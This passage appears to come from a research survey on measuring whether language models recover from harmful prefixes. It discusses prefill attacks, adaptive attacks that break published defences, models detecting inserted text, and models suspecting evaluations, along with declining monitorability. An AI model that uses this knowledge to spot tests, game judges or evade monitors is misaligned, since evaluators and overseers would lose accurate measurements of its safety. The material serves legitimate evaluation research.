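| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 77% |

Mistral scored perfectly with the most likely tokens, but its probability of a harmful response was about one in five. The Qwen models looked fifty times safer than Mistral on plain requests but were more vulnerable when the requests were disguised, so reachability on plain requests is a poor predictor of behaviour under attack.

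Kapoor and colleagues compared the tree's estimates with real samples. For each model, they sampled 100 answers to each of 540 request-disguise pairs and had a different judge score them. The rank correlation between estimated and sampled harm ranged from 0.53 to 0.73. Picking the disguise with the highest estimate for each request produced 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful answers as picking one at random. A tester with limited time can therefore use the estimates to decide which disguises to test first.

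One weakness of the estimate as a measure of recovery is its short horizon. Eight tokens are about half a dozen words, enough to show whether a model has begun to comply but not whether it would stop later. The published figures therefore mostly measure how likely a harmful opening is. To estimate recovery, a tester would have to start the tree of possible continuations after a harmful prefix and follow it much further, but the tree can double in size with every token.

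The tree can also miss most of the probability. If two tokens always covered 99% of the probability at each step, the tree would contain at least 92% of the total. If they covered only 80%, it would contain 17%. Kapoor and colleagues leave the missing part uncounted, so for a given judge the result is a lower bound. Ordinary sampling has no such gap, and a few dozen samples per request would probably have exposed Mistral's problem too. The tree is more useful for very small probabilities, since a tester would need about 500 samples on average to see an event with a probability of 0.002. The tree also requires access to token probabilities, which many hosted services don't provide in full.

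### Attackers who adapt

All the tests so far use prefixes or disguises chosen in advance. A real attacker can learn how a defence works and keep changing the attack until it succeeds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

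In each automated attack, a program proposes inputs, scores the responses and uses the most promising inputs to propose new ones. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 people. On a subset of the tests, the participants together broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This isn't a comparison at equal effort, because hundreds of people have many more ideas and attempts than one program.

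Three of the 12 defences trained the model on known attacks, as recovery training does. One had a 2% attack success rate on a fixed test and 96% under an adaptive attack. Another, Circuit Breakers, failed in every case. Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image recognition, where training on a fixed set of disturbances also failed to generalise. Searching for new disturbances throughout training did work there, but it protected only against the kind of disturbance included in the search.

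None of the 12 defences was recovery training with harmful prefixes, so we can't use the 90% figure to estimate how often that method would fail. The figure is still a reason to give less weight to a near-zero score on fixed prefixes, and so is DAT's higher failure rate under Akhondzadeh and colleagues' stronger version of PAIR.

An adaptive test of recovery should let the attacker choose the request, the prefix and the sampling settings, with full knowledge of how the developer trained the model. Testers should report the attack success rate against the number of attempts, because a model with a 5% rate after ten attempts is much less robust than one with the same rate after ten thousand. Human reviewers should also check the successful attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of overcoming the model's refusals. Even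 then, a low success rate doesn't rule out that a different attacker would succeed more often.

### Text the model did not write

Prefilling tests rely on a model treating inserted text much like its own. Some models can partly tell the difference, which could make a test misleading. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, prefilled Claude models' answers with a word that did not fit, such as "bread". In the next turn, the models typically described the word as an accident.

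Lindsey then repeated the test but added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's internal state before the answer. The model accepted the word as intentional. So it seems to use both its earlier activations and how odd a word looks to judge whether the word was its own. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Lindsey stresses that this ability is unreliable.

This slightly weakens the explanation based on Ortega and colleagues' concept of self-delusion, in which the model has no information showing that someone else wrote the prefix. Some models apparently have this information but may not use it when deciding how to continue.

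Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured the two abilities separately. *Detection* means correctly identifying inserted text when asked, and *resistance* means moving away from what the text implies. They tested trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent or big-budget video games, since a model may refuse to continue harmful text simply because it is harmful. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings, then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer.

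Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged its own text. With more helpful prompting, it detected up to 95% of insertions in its reasoning. Across eight models, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. When the start of the answer was prefilled, Opus 4.5 identified the text as foreign but still followed it in 28% of cases, and resisted it without identifying it in 12%. An unfamiliar style mainly affected detection, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected resistance.

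A model may recover from a harmful prefix without recognising it as foreign, or recognise it and still fail to recover. How closely the prefix matches the model's own style may matter less for recovery than for detection, but nobody has established this for harmful text. The safest approach is to compare how often the model recovers from its own prefixes and from foreign ones of similar content and length. If it recovers much more often from the foreign prefixes, results based on them overstate how well it would deal with its own mistakes.

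Asking a model whether it wrote something is a poor substitute for this comparison. In tests that continued seriously harmful behaviour, Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of the inserted passages, but Wang and colleagues had no passages it had actually written to compare them with. On software tasks, the newer Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Hidden formatting tags also revealed some insertions, and removing the tags substantially changed the results. A tester should therefore inspect the exact text that reaches the model, much as NVIDIA's engineers had to notice the distorted poles.

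### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. If such a model refuses more readily when tested, its measured recovery probability will be higher than its recovery probability in ordinary use.

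The 96% figure alone doesn't show that suspicion changed the model's behaviour. To find out, a tester can put the same harmful prefixes into two settings. One looks like a benchmark, and the other resembles real use by including ordinary instructions, a longer history and some unfinished work. A difference in recovery would roughly show how misleading the benchmark is. The two settings have to be equally difficult, or the tester might mistake the effect of a harder conversation for the effect of suspicion.

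Reading the model's reasoning for mentions of a test is less reliable, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. AISI found that recent models can solve harder problems without written reasoning and are better at controlling what they write when told to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

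A model's suspicion that it is being tested probably distorts some measurements of recovery more than others. Prefilling a downloaded model with a harmful opening looks nearly identical in a test and in a real attack, so any extra caution should appear in both. A harmful answer that develops by accident during a long, ordinary task looks much less like a test, so a model that recovers well in tests might not recover there.
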